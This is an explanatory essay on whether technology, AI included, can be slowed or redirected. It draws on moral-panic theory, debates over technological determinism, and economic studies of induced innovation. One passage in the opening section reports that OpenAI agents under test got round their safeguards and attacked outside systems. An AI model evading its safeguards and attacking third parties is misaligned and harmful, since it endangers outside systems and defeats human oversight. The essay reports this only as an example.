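# Can the pace of technology be steered, and what do past technology panics show about fears of AI?

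## What does it mean to steer technology, and what is a technology panic?

Steering a technology means influencing how it develops and how people use it. Governments, companies and the public all try to do this, and in September 2026 they openly disagreed about whether to steer artificial intelligence (AI). Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to improve its systems more slowly, and Sam Altman, who heads its rival OpenAI, agreed. US President Donald Trump refused to slow development and called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax", as The Indian Express reported in *The AI safety debate*. The conservative columnist Josh Hammer, in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), and Wonkette, a website that despises the AI companies, in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026), agree on little else but both called the alarm a moral panic.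 The Patriot Post, in *AI* (2026), judged a slowdown nearly impossible.

In their replies to Amodei, Hammer denies the danger, while The Patriot Post doubts that anyone can act on it. People often treat these as the same claim. To test either one, we first need to know what would count as steering and what someone asserts by calling an alarm a panic.

### Four things that steering can mean

A new painkiller, for example, reaches patients after a laboratory finds the molecule, a regulator licenses it and doctors prescribe it. Anyone who wants to influence this process can intervene at four different points.

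The most obvious way to steer research is to change its speed. If a government doubles a laboratory's grant, the chemists may find a drug in six years instead of ten; if it halves the grant, they may need fifteen. Only the date of discovery changes. A funder can also change the direction of research without changing the total budget, for example by paying the chemists to look for a non-addictive painkiller instead of a stronger opioid. They work just as fast but end up with a different drug. This kind of steering is easy to overlook because nobody sees the drugs that researchers didn't look for.

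Once the molecule exists, the regulator can still change the release date, for instance by asking for two more years of trials. This makes patients wait but doesn't change what chemists know. After the drug is licensed, its use can still be limited. A health ministry can confine it to hospitals, insurers can decline to pay for it, and doctors can reserve it for dying patients. Unlike discovery, use can also be reversed. A drug that millions once took may later be prescribed only by specialists, while the instructions for making it remain in the journals.

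Success at one of these points is weak evidence about the others. The fact that a molecule cannot be uninvented is no objection to a prescription rule. A strict prescription rule, in turn, doesn't prove that the country could have slowed the chemists, who may well work abroad. Which point matters most depends on where the harm arises. If the drug hurts only the people who take it, control over use may be enough. If the danger lies in the laboratory, as with a virus that can escape, a licensing rule comes too late. This kind of danger has already appeared in AI. During testing, agents built by OpenAI (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got round their safeguards and attacked outside systems. The Indian Express calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company they attacked. A later release date would not by itself have prevented the attack.

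All four kinds of steering appear in the AI dispute, where they are usually all called a "slowdown". OpenAI changed the speed of research when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after its security incidents. Amodei's proposal is partly about direction, because he wants capabilities to improve slowly enough for work on monitoring, security and alignment (matching an AI system's goals to human values) to catch up, which would shift the balance between the two kinds of research. OpenAI changed a release date as early as 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 over worries about fake news and spam. Its critics now recall that case in The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026). As for use, *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (Picardo, 2026) describes school departments that have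 no say over how fast chatbots improve but have moved assessment into the classroom because a chatbot can write a passable essay in seconds.

Keeping the four apart also makes some positions easier to understand. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, delayed his company's AI agent, Muse, over safety concerns and in the same month opposed an industry-wide slowdown. The two are consistent because he accepts that each company may choose its own release dates but objects to a common limit on the pace of research.

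Slowing development is also much less drastic than halting it. Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that someone had reason to want, either temporarily or permanently. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called for such restraint when he told The Indian Express that the world needs an indefinite moratorium on the most capable systems. Amodei has said that he does not want development to stop. Evidence that a moratorium would fail therefore does not settle whether Amodei's proposal to slow down would fail.

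### Moral panic and technology panic

A moral panic is a sudden rise in public alarm about a perceived threat to a society's values, out of proportion to the harm. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term its modern meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which examined the outcry over the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups whose scuffles at seaside resorts drew heavy newspaper coverage in the 1960s. In the rough sequence he found, the public comes to see a person, group or event as a threat to its values, and the press stereotypes it. Editors, bishops and politicians take positions, and recognised experts offer diagnoses and cures. Then the matter fades or changes form.

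The last phrase of that definition matters most. In his introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen discussed five elements of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, broad agreement that the threat is serious, disproportion, and volatility, meaning that the alarm flares up and dies down quickly. An observer can establish the first three from opinion polls and newspapers. Disproportion is harder to establish because it requires some measure of the harm to compare with the alarm. Volatility depends on how the alarm ends. So a columnist who calls a current alarm a moral panic is claiming to know both how large the danger is and that the worry will pass. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* makes that prediction openly.

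Calling a public alarm a "panic" implies that the fear was excessive. Suppose parents, newspapers and members of parliament all raise the alarm about a new painkiller. Historians will call the campaign far-sighted if the drug turns out to addict one patient in ten, but a panic if it addicts one in a million, even though the worried people behaved the same way in both cases.

Cohen used his term more carefully than many who have since borrowed it. He insisted that the label assumes people exaggerate the extent of what they fear, either compared with what more reliable sources report or compared with more serious problems, but doesn't mean that the thing they fear is imaginary. Wonkette makes both complaints about researchers who quit their AI teams, saying that they have invented a danger and that they ignore the real one of a warming climate. Cohen also thought the word "panic" was unfortunate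 because it suggests irrationality and a frenzied crowd, but he eventually decided to keep it as an extended metaphor.

Cohen's critics asked what right sociologists have to assume that the public's reaction is too strong. Cohen answered that in many cases the harm can be counted. If false asylum claims come to about 200 a year, then talk of a country "flooded" with bogus asylum seekers is out of proportion. That seems right, but counting works best for harms that have already happened. Projections can be scrutinized too, as Cohen held, but this seldom yields a figure as firm as 200. Picardo, who applies Cohen's model to AI in schools, concedes that nobody yet knows the true size of the harm. If he is right, nobody has yet shown whether the alarm is in proportion. Alarmed people may protest that their own case is different, but this doesn't help settle the question, because Cohen observed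 that each panic comes with the message that it is "not just a moral panic".

"Technology panic" is a more neutral term. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) defines technology panics as times when the general population is intensely worried about a certain technology. Her definition doesn't require the worry to be disproportionate, so a technology panic may or may not be justified. It also covers fears that fit Cohen's category of moral panics badly. Cohen did not count the British alarm over "mad cow disease" as a moral panic, because people argued about it mainly as a technical risk and only secondarily as a moral failing, though he admitted that the line was thin. The fear that AI could kill large numbers of people resembles the mad cow case, while the fear that it will teach pupils to cheat is closer to the panic over the Mods and Rockers.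 Even "technology panic" is not perfectly neutral, because the word "panic" keeps its old associations and Orben's main examples are worries about children and radio or television that now strike most people as quaint.

### "It is a false alarm" and "nothing can be done"

A false alarm is a warning of harm that turns out not to be real. Someone who dismisses a fear as a false alarm makes a claim about what the technology does, and usually supports it with earlier fears that proved unfounded. Dossier lists nine, from writing to social media. The Blaze bases its argument on GPT-2, which looked dangerous to its makers in 2019 and looks primitive today.

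Someone can fully accept the danger and still make the other dismissal, which is a version of what the economist Albert Hirschman called the futility thesis. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), Hirschman began classifying the arguments that opponents of reform had used since the French Revolution, a task he completed in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He argued that when a reform has a popular aim, its opponents gain little by attacking the aim, so they endorse it and attack the means. He found three ways of doing this. Under the perversity thesis, the reform will worsen the condition it is meant to cure. Under the futility thesis, it will fail to "make a dent". Under the jeopardy thesis, it will not be worthwhile because it endangers some earlier achievement.

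The futility argument Hirschman described holds that reformers change the surface of society while its deep structures stay where they are. He called this a "law of no-motion". When the argument is applied to technology, what supposedly cannot be altered is itself a process of change. Both versions hold that trying to alter the outcome is useless because it will come about anyway.

Hirschman's three theses help distinguish the objections to slowing AI. The Patriot Post argues futility when it calls a slowdown nearly impossible. The Blaze argues jeopardy when it warns that an international AI regime could import limits on speech that the US Constitution forbids. The race argument, that whoever slows down only hands the technology to a less careful rival, is often mistaken for a futility argument, but it is really a perversity argument because the predicted result is worse. Hirschman remarked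 that the same person can hardly claim both that a measure will have no effect and that it will badly backfire. A defender of the race argument can reply that the technology will arrive on the same date and only its owner will change, which is coherent but still means that slowing down makes a difference.

None of this refutes the futility argument. Hirschman described a type of reasoning that can still be right in particular cases, and such objections are "often wrong", not always wrong, according to The New York Review of Books's summary of his finding. He also thought that progressives out of power use the same arguments as conservatives, and that they have bad habits of their own, such as claiming that disaster is certain unless everyone acts at once. His catalogue is mainly a reason to ask for evidence. The futility thesis is simple, and he noted that this makes it more appealing, because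 its user doesn't have to weigh costs against benefits.

It also matters whether a speaker means that technology "cannot" be steered or that it "will not" be. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto expects no slowdown because he thinks one would need both Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and both have rejected it. This forecast about their decisions may well be correct, but it does not show that they would be unable to slow the technology if they chose to.

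### Why each dismissal needs its own evidence

Whether a technology is dangerous and whether anyone can stop it are separate questions. A regulator might successfully ban a harmless painkiller because of a baseless rumour, while police everywhere might fail to stop a lethal drug that anyone can cook from household ingredients. Toxicologists can judge a drug's danger from trials and death records, but they have no special expertise in whether a ban would work. That depends on how many people can make the drug, what equipment they need, whether inspectors would notice, and whether governments care enough to enforce the ban.

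Commentators on AI hold opposite combinations of views about its danger and the prospect of slowing it. Alberto thinks the danger is real and expects no slowdown. Hammer thinks the panic is baseless, yet he warns that an industry-wide shutdown would be "suicidal" and expects the people he calls doomsayers to prevail in the short term. He would have little reason to fear a shutdown unless he believed that AI development could be stopped.

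A little notation shows what each dismissal has to establish. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *q* the probability that an attempt at steering would avert the harm if it is true, *H* the size of the harm, and *C* the cost of the attempt, including whatever the attempt itself damages. On the crudest reckoning the attempt is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

People who call a fear a false alarm are claiming that *p* is close to zero, and people who call steering futile are claiming that *q* is. Merely doubting the danger or the chance of steering doesn't establish either claim. If *p* and *q* are both one in ten, their product is one in a hundred, which is negligible when the harm is some spoiled homework but considerable when it is a great many deaths. People who raise the alarm also have to argue for both factors, because proving that a danger is terrible does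 not raise *q*.

Whether technology can be steered and whether people fear it are logically separate questions, but in practice people's beliefs about control and their fears affect each other. If every company is sure that its rivals won't slow down, none will, so the belief that slowing down is futile becomes self-fulfilling. Fear can instead make steering more likely, and Krueger sees more political will for action now that the public is worried. Orben adds that a sense of powerlessness contributes to alarm, because people who see technology as the main force behind social change, and feel unable to control it, are quick to blame it for whatever troubles them. She cites a 1998 study in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped.

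## Why do some people think technological change cannot be stopped?

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society, while society has little power over that course. Just over half of the policymakers in a survey that Orben cites agreed with the first part of this view. The communication scholar Cees Hamelink reported the survey in 1998, when the web was a few years old, so it is weak evidence of opinion today. In Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary sees the same assumption in almost everything influential Americans say about AI, from Senator Bernie Sanders to the computer scientists who know it best, though this is his impression rather than a poll result. Zachary adds that most academic specialists believe the reverse, that societies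 shape their technologies.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner noticed that writers describe technological change as a flow nobody can resist, yet also credit people with a free choice at every step. He quotes Clark Kerr, who studied industrial societies and wrote that "an argument against industrialization in general is now futile". The belief that technology cannot be stopped can also serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed runaway technology for the regime's crimes, a defence that Winner rejects.

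The belief that technological change cannot be stopped may be true even though it is convenient. People who hold it have argued that inventions come in a fixed order, that if one inventor fails another will succeed, that rivals punish any society that rejects a useful technology, and that someone will eventually build whatever is possible.

### Inventions come in an order

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. He read this as claiming both that technology develops in a fixed sequence and that each stage imposes a certain social order. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits the essay with renewing the debate among historians of technology.

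Heilbroner thought that technologies develop in a fixed sequence, so no society could reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He observed that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that technology makes few leaps, since nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also suggested that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

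He gave two reasons why such an order should exist. People can't build what they don't understand, so their knowledge limits what they can make. They also need the skill and industry to make the parts. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, who wanted an engine that did useful work, struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. An industry of steam engines needed accurate iron casting, at least the beginnings of a machine-tool trade, and other manufacturers who could adapt their products to the new machine. All of this took capital, which accumulated slowly.

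This argument gives good reason to think that some technologies must come before others, but much less reason to think that the next stage is bound to follow. Steam engines require good cylinders, for example, but a country with good cylinders may still not build any steam engines. Heilbroner mentions Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator as a machine born too soon, but the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that workshops of Babbage's time could probably have met the required tolerances. Babbage conceived a programmable calculator in the 1820s, but engineers did not complete most of his device until 1991. If Sandberg is right, it went unbuilt for much of that time because nobody was willing to pay for it and see it through.

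Heilbroner conceded much of this himself. He knew of no empirical studies of the question, and he admitted that people looking back on a sequence can easily mistake "after" for "because of". He accepted that some societies take little interest in new production technology and that rewards and policy influence where inventors put their effort. Interchangeable parts, for instance, appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. In the terms of the previous section, he thought the order of stages was roughly fixed but the direction of effort was partly open.

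Even the hand-mill is a doubtful example. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites the historian Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they preferred central water-mills, where they could more easily collect dues from the peasants. So the lords, whom the hand-mill had supposedly produced, were trying to choose a different technology for the sake of their income.

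The strict claim that technology imposes a social order is also weak. Heilbroner repeats the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's observation that engineers said the typewriter had brought women into offices, even though Japan also had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner settled on "soft determinism", the view that machines strongly influence how people organise production but don't determine a country's politics.

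Although people remember Robert Heilbroner's 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?" as a defence of technological determinism, he thought the problem belonged to a particular period, in which societies had released the forces of technical change but had only rudimentary means of guiding them. It would last, he wrote, until the public gained far more control over technology than it had then. On this account, technology feels unstoppable because institutions are weak, and people can build stronger ones.

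### If one inventor fails, another will succeed

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and his colleague Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The best-known case is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each worked out. In the 1961 paper that Heilbroner cites, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He claimed that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if they hadn't stopped work when they saw the result in print.

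Suppose five laboratories are looking for the same painkiller, and each has an even chance of finding it within ten years. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is each laboratory's chance and *n* the number of laboratories. With five laboratories this comes to about 97%. If one of them burns down, it is still about 94%. No single laboratory matters much, and the same goes for a single genius or a chemist who resigns on principle.

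Now suppose that all five laboratories stay open but lose most of their funding, so that each one's chance falls from 50% to 5%. The chance that anyone finds the drug drops to about 23%. The inventors are as replaceable as before, but they all depend on the same money. Ogburn and Thomas's list is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a whole society withholds funds or permission. It includes only things that several people discovered, so it leaves out anything that nobody was allowed to look for.

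It matters where the laboratories are. If each of the five is in a different country, a ban by one government stops only one of them, and the chance of discovery barely changes. Simultaneous invention is therefore a problem for anyone trying to hold back a technology alone, but a much smaller one for an agreement that covers all the places where the work could be done.

Heilbroner also quotes Gilfillan's count of how inventions cluster: 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight ways of prospecting for minerals underground and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that technology follows a determinate path, but demand explains them at least as well. There are most likely 20 or 30 methods of birth control because a great many people wanted to prevent pregnancy. Such demand is a social cause, and laws, prices and customs can change it.

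Some inventions came long after people could first have made them. Sandberg calls these "sleeping beauties" and gives the example of semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances, which people took a long time to invest in. Such cases are easy to miss because there are no rival inventors claiming credit.

### Rivals punish those who decline

Some determinists rely on statistics. The American historian Henry Adams estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a sixty-four-fold rise, and he concluded that this acceleration followed a law that would not change to suit people. Winner replies that Adams should have looked at more ordinary causes, such as America's growing population, its new industrial cities and its shrinking frontier. A growth curve only describes what has happened so far, so we need to know what caused the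 growth to judge whether people could change it.

One reason, according to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is that several trends seem to persist whatever particular people want. Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on technological determinism and now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave examples in a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The density of transistors on a chip has grown so regularly that engineers could predict it years ahead. Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war economic paths within a decade of their devastation. Farming took hold even though, on the evidence Dafoe mentions, it probably left the median person less healthy and worse off for thousands of years. Its success would be hard to explain if history were simply the sum of what people try to achieve.

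A common answer to determinism is that technology merely opens a door. The military historian Alex Roland takes this view in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *War and Technology* (2009). The philosopher Petr Jedlička develops Roland's image in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), where he identifies two human decisions, one to invent a weapon and another to adopt it. Dafoe agrees that technology opens a door, but says that military and economic competition "forces us through". When one group adopts a technology for the advantage it brings, that group grows richer or stronger, and its neighbours then have to adopt the technology too or lose their resources to the group. After enough rounds, nearly everyone has the technology, including people who never wanted it. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism.

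Dafoe distinguishes his mechanism from other ideas called determinism. The one he finds easiest to accept is "technological politics", in which people build their aims into objects. The planners of Paris, for example, laid out straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. The technology shaped behaviour, but the planners controlled it. Older writers went much further and treated technology as an agent. The French thinker Jacques Ellul held that *la technique*, his word for the totality of rational methods, obeys its own laws. Dafoe's mechanism needs no such agent, because rivalry among people is enough to drive it.

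This makes it the most convincing of the four arguments, but it works only under certain conditions. The technology has to give its user an edge over rivals, so the argument is of little use for explaining technologies that few people want. Sandberg thinks this lack of demand is why bans on human reproductive cloning have held. Somebody also has to adopt the technology first, because if every rival declines, nobody is under pressure. Adopters must be able to reach those who abstain, through trade or war. The process also takes time, so the argument explains which ways of life prevail over long periods and large regions much better than it explains what a particular government will do in the next ten years.

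Even where these conditions hold, the outcome is uncertain. In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, Bertram makes a similar argument within Marxist theory, but claims only that more advanced technology raises a society's chance of survival. PoliSciData, a website that summarises political science research, describes a study which found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states. If so, competitive pressure varies with international politics, and diplomacy may be able to reduce it.

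A state can also feel this pressure when its rival isn't really competing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinted at German interest. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb before Germany did. Zachary recounts in Technology and Society that the Germans never mounted a sustained effort. Americans built the bomb in response to a competitor they had largely imagined. Better intelligence about Germany might have changed their decision, which suggests that competition alone did not determine the outcome.

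Dafoe advises reformers to look for changes that will last and warns them against efforts that the system will cancel out. By his own reasoning, an agreement that binds the main rivals is a change that will last, provided that they can check on each other, because it removes the advantage of going first.

### "Eventually" is not a date

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has put forward a broader claim, the technological completion conjecture. Sandberg quotes the 2009 version, in which Bostrom predicts that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

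Bostrom is talking about capabilities, such as flight, rather than every device that could provide them. Sandberg points out that nobody could build every possible machine, because the number of designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. With only ten kinds of component and a hundred places to put them, there are 10¹⁰⁰ arrangements, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. He rightly considers this objection uninteresting, since a civilisation that can fly loses little by not trying every shape of wing.

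More importantly, the conjecture puts no limit on how late a capability may arrive. It implies only that somebody will have it at some time. Leonardo da Vinci imagined a machine that would fly with an airscrew, and helicopters arrived some four centuries later. Bostrom's claim would have been equally true if the gap had been forty years or four thousand. Someone who argues that a law against a technology is pointless because the technology is coming within the decade needs evidence about that decade, which the conjecture can't supply.

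Inventions also do not have to arrive in a fixed order. Some depend on others, as telescopes depend on clear glass, but many pairs are independent and either could come first. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they might have spared the Americas the epidemics that European ships brought. He also imagines a world that developed space rockets before nuclear weapons and had settlements beyond the Earth by the time a nuclear war became possible. In both histories, people end up with the same technologies we have, but far fewer of them may die.

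So even if a technology is inevitable in Bostrom's sense, the harm from it can be avoidable, because a delay may give people time to prepare a defence. The chance that steering averts the harm (*q* in the previous section) can therefore still be well above zero. Sandberg therefore recommends speeding up the technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it.

The conjecture is more troubling when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and deadly. Large populations always contain a few people who will do what everyone else has renounced, and one of them may be enough. Sandberg expects that someone will sooner or later develop weapons of this kind whatever the law says. He thinks technology is hard to steer because so many people act independently, not because it has a will of its own. But he also treats the danger as a reason for people to coordinate so that the conjecture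 does not come true, which would make no sense if it were a law of nature. It is a guess about what people will do, supported mainly by things they have already built. We can't count the capabilities that nobody has obtained, and because the conjecture sets no deadline, even a ban that has held for fifty years can't refute it.

### When people can still change a technology

From the 1980s, sociologists challenged determinism by studying how particular machines were developed. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the bicycle. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled model of the 1870s as an exciting sporting machine, while many women and older riders saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker called these different views of the same object "interpretive flexibility". Makers tried several designs before the low bicycle with two equal wheels won, and its success depended a good deal on which riders'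 problems they chose to solve. MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman gathered similar work in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985), which argued that economic interests, the state and relations between men and women all affect what engineers design.

These studies are strong evidence that a technology can take more than one form, and weaker evidence that a society could have done without it. Riders and makers determined what form the bicycle took, but nothing in its history suggests that they could easily have ended up without one. Dafoe similarly complains that the sociologists had good tools for studying decisions in workshops and meetings, and wrongly dismissed questions about long trends that they could not answer with those tools. Winner, whose own book had taken fears of runaway technology seriously, later objected that the new theories were useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly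 impotent" in the face of present ones.

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the two camps. He studied large systems such as electricity networks and argued that society has more influence over a system when it is young, but the system gains more influence over society as it ages. He called this effect "technological momentum". For example, once people in a city built around the car have bought houses far from their work and shops have moved out to the motorway, redesigning the city for pedestrians is enormously expensive. People keep the system going because they have invested in it and would lose by a change, but a government may decide to pay for that change. Dafoe suspects that many claims about societies locked into the wrong technology are overstated.

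If Hughes is right, it makes sense to act early, but David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes this difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the economy and daily life depend on it so much that change is slow and expensive. For example, someone who wanted to limit car traffic and suburban sprawl could have done so easily in 1900, but would have had trouble explaining why it was necessary.

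The dilemma is more serious when a technology's effects are harder to foresee. Sandberg remarks that people envisaged some uses and misuses of aircraft, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering before the technologies existed. Slow and indirect effects, such as how cars would change the layout of cities, are much harder to predict. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts, and instead recommended choosing technologies that people can still alter after they are widely used, so that a mistake discovered late is not too expensive to correct.

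## How do governments speed up, redirect or slow a technology?

Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies they could alter later, but governments seldom pick technologies themselves. Most inventors work for companies or universities, and governments influence them mainly by changing what an invention earns, what it costs to develop, or whether anyone may sell it.

### How a policy reaches inventors

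Before developing a new painkiller, a company compares the cost of the research with the profit it expects, allowing for the chance that the research fails. A research subsidy lowers that cost. Economists usually defend subsidies by arguing that inventors keep only part of the value they create, so they do less research than would be good for society. The economist David Popp estimated in *Lessons From Patents* (2003) that the median energy patent eventually saved $14.5 million of energy in the industries he studied, which spent about $2.25 million on research per patent.

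A purchase guarantee raises the expected profit from developing a technology. For example, the government might promise to buy ten million doses of a new drug at a fixed price if the drug works, so the company doesn't have to worry about finding customers. If the research fails, taxpayers usually owe nothing.

A tax influences inventors by changing what their customers will pay for. When a tax raises the price of petrol, drivers will pay more for a car that burns less of it, which gives manufacturers a reason to design one. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that inventors look for ways to save whatever has become expensive, an idea economists now call induced innovation.

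Licensing affects when a company can start earning from a product. A patent lasts 20 years in most countries, so two more years of trials often mean two fewer years of protected sales, and a drug that was barely worth developing may no longer be worth developing at all. Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to choose safer designs. It works badly against very large harms, because a company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, even if its product does $100 billion of damage.

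A ban removes the legal market for a product, so most companies will stop trying to develop it. State laboratories and criminals may carry on, and some researchers will turn to legal substitutes. A cap limits a total, such as the tonnes of a pollutant that power stations may emit. If companies can trade permits under the cap, the permits have a price, and inventors respond to it much as they would to a tax.

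Two policies with the same aim can lead inventors to improve a technology in different ways. Popp studied US patents for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal-fired power stations. Before 1990, most new stations had to install a scrubber that removed 90% of the gas. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because nobody gained by exceeding 90%. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable permits, so a station saved money on every extra tonne it removed. Scrubber patents became less common, but Popp found that each year's new knowledge raised removal efficiency by 1.71%. In 1995, power stations installed 11 new units that removed at least 95%.

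So a policy can lead to fewer but better inventions. Economists often take cases like this as a reason to prefer prices to rules, but ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), a review from an American think tank, concludes that correcting prices is not enough and that clear performance standards matter too. The main problem with the scrubber rule was probably that it rewarded nobody for beating the standard, rather than that it set one.

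### Why early choices reinforce themselves

These instruments can change the direction of research as well as its speed. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents the best-known theory of direction. It describes an economy that can produce the same things with "dirty" machines, such as those that burn fossil fuel, or with "clean" ones. In every period, each scientist chooses to improve whichever kind offers the higher expected profit.

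Three forces affect that choice. Scarce goods fetch higher prices, which draws scientists towards the backward technology. A larger industry buys more machines, which draws them towards the dominant one. Scientists also build on what exists, so a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one. If both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed, the three forces combine, apart from a small correction, into

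*R* = (*A*c / *A*d)ᵏ, with *k* = (1 − α)(ε − 1).

Here *R* is the expected profit from clean research divided by that from dirty research, and *A*c and *A*d are the average quality of clean and dirty machines. The share of machines in production is α, and ε measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty energy. When they switch easily, ε is above one and *k* is positive, so research on the technology that is ahead has the higher expected profit.

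Suppose that α is one third and ε is 3, which makes *k* equal to 4/3. If clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, clean research earns only about 40% as much as dirty research, so scientists improve the dirty machines. By the time clean machines are a quarter as good, clean research earns about 16% as much, so even scientists who would prefer to work on them have a stronger reason not to. An early lead for dirty technology is enough to cause this, even if nobody prefers it. In the model, pollution eventually passes a point of no return.

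For the same reason, a temporary subsidy can be enough to reverse the situation. A government can subsidize the profits from clean inventions so that scientists switch to them. Clean machines then improve while dirty ones stand still, and the government can end the subsidy once clean research is more profitable without it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this can prevent disaster without sacrificing long-run growth, provided that clean energy is a strong enough substitute for dirty energy and the environment starts in good enough condition. If clean energy is a weaker substitute, the intervention has to be permanent, because economic growth keeps raising demand for the dirty product. If people need the two together, disaster can be prevented only by ending growth.

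In this model, delay raises the subsidy needed and prolongs the period of slow growth, even apart from the added pollution. With the numbers above, a government that acts when clean machines are half as good as dirty ones must add about $1.50 to every dollar of clean profit. If it waits until they are a quarter as good, it must add more than $5. If machines improve by 2% a year, the economy takes three years after the early switch to gain the output that the old course would have added in one, and six years after the late switch.

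The paper also recommends combining a carbon tax to reduce present emissions with a research subsidy to change what scientists work on. A tax alone could do both, but it would have to be so high that it damaged the economy more than necessary.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that knowledge of one technology helps little with the other. When the authors let some knowledge pass between the two, their conclusions still hold within limits. They also assume that scientists never run short of improvements to make. If dirty machines become harder to improve, researchers will leave them even without a subsidy, and the early lead matters less.

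### What patents show

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether prices change what people invent. Energy became much more expensive during the oil crises of the 1970s, for reasons that had little to do with inventors. Of the solar energy patents in his data, Americans applied for 10 in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

A rise like that might simply reflect a general boom in patenting or a run of good ideas. To account for a general boom, Popp measured each technology's share of all domestic patent applications instead of the raw number. To account for good ideas, he used citations in newer patents, since a year whose patents are cited often probably produced knowledge worth building on. He could then separate the effect of prices from the effect of useful earlier work.

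Across 11 energy technologies, he found a long-run elasticity of 0.354, meaning a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises energy patenting by about 3.5%. More than half of the effect arrives within five years. But the effect is moderate, since even a doubling of energy prices would raise patenting by only about 28% on this estimate.

Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, because inventors make the easier improvements first. In an earlier draft, Popp (1999) suggested that some of the first wave came from existing ideas that people took "off the shelf" when prices made them worth selling. If so, the increase in patenting partly reflected faster use of old ideas rather than faster invention.

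Popp's data cover the whole United States, so anything else that changed nationally in the same years could distort the result. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2012), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change*, ran a stricter test by comparing car companies with one another. They used patents filed in all of Europe, Japan and the United States, which excludes most worthless ones. These included about 6,500 patents since 1978 for clean cars (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and about 18,500 for the internal combustion engine.

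Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because taxes do, and each company sells more in some countries than in others. A rise in French fuel tax therefore matters more to a company that sells mostly in France. Hémous, Martin and Van Reenen (2016) and their co-authors used these differences to compare companies facing different fuel prices in the same year, while removing the effects of anything that affected all of them at once. Companies facing higher fuel prices invented more clean technology and less dirty technology. In the published version, a 10% higher fuel price went with roughly 10% more clean patents and 5 or 6% fewer dirty ones.

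The car data also support the idea that early choices reinforce themselves. A company with many clean patents was more likely to produce further clean ones, and so was a company whose inventors lived in countries with a lot of clean patenting. The same was true of dirty technology. This is the strongest evidence for the theory, though it comes from a single industry, one where buyers can easily switch between clean and dirty products.

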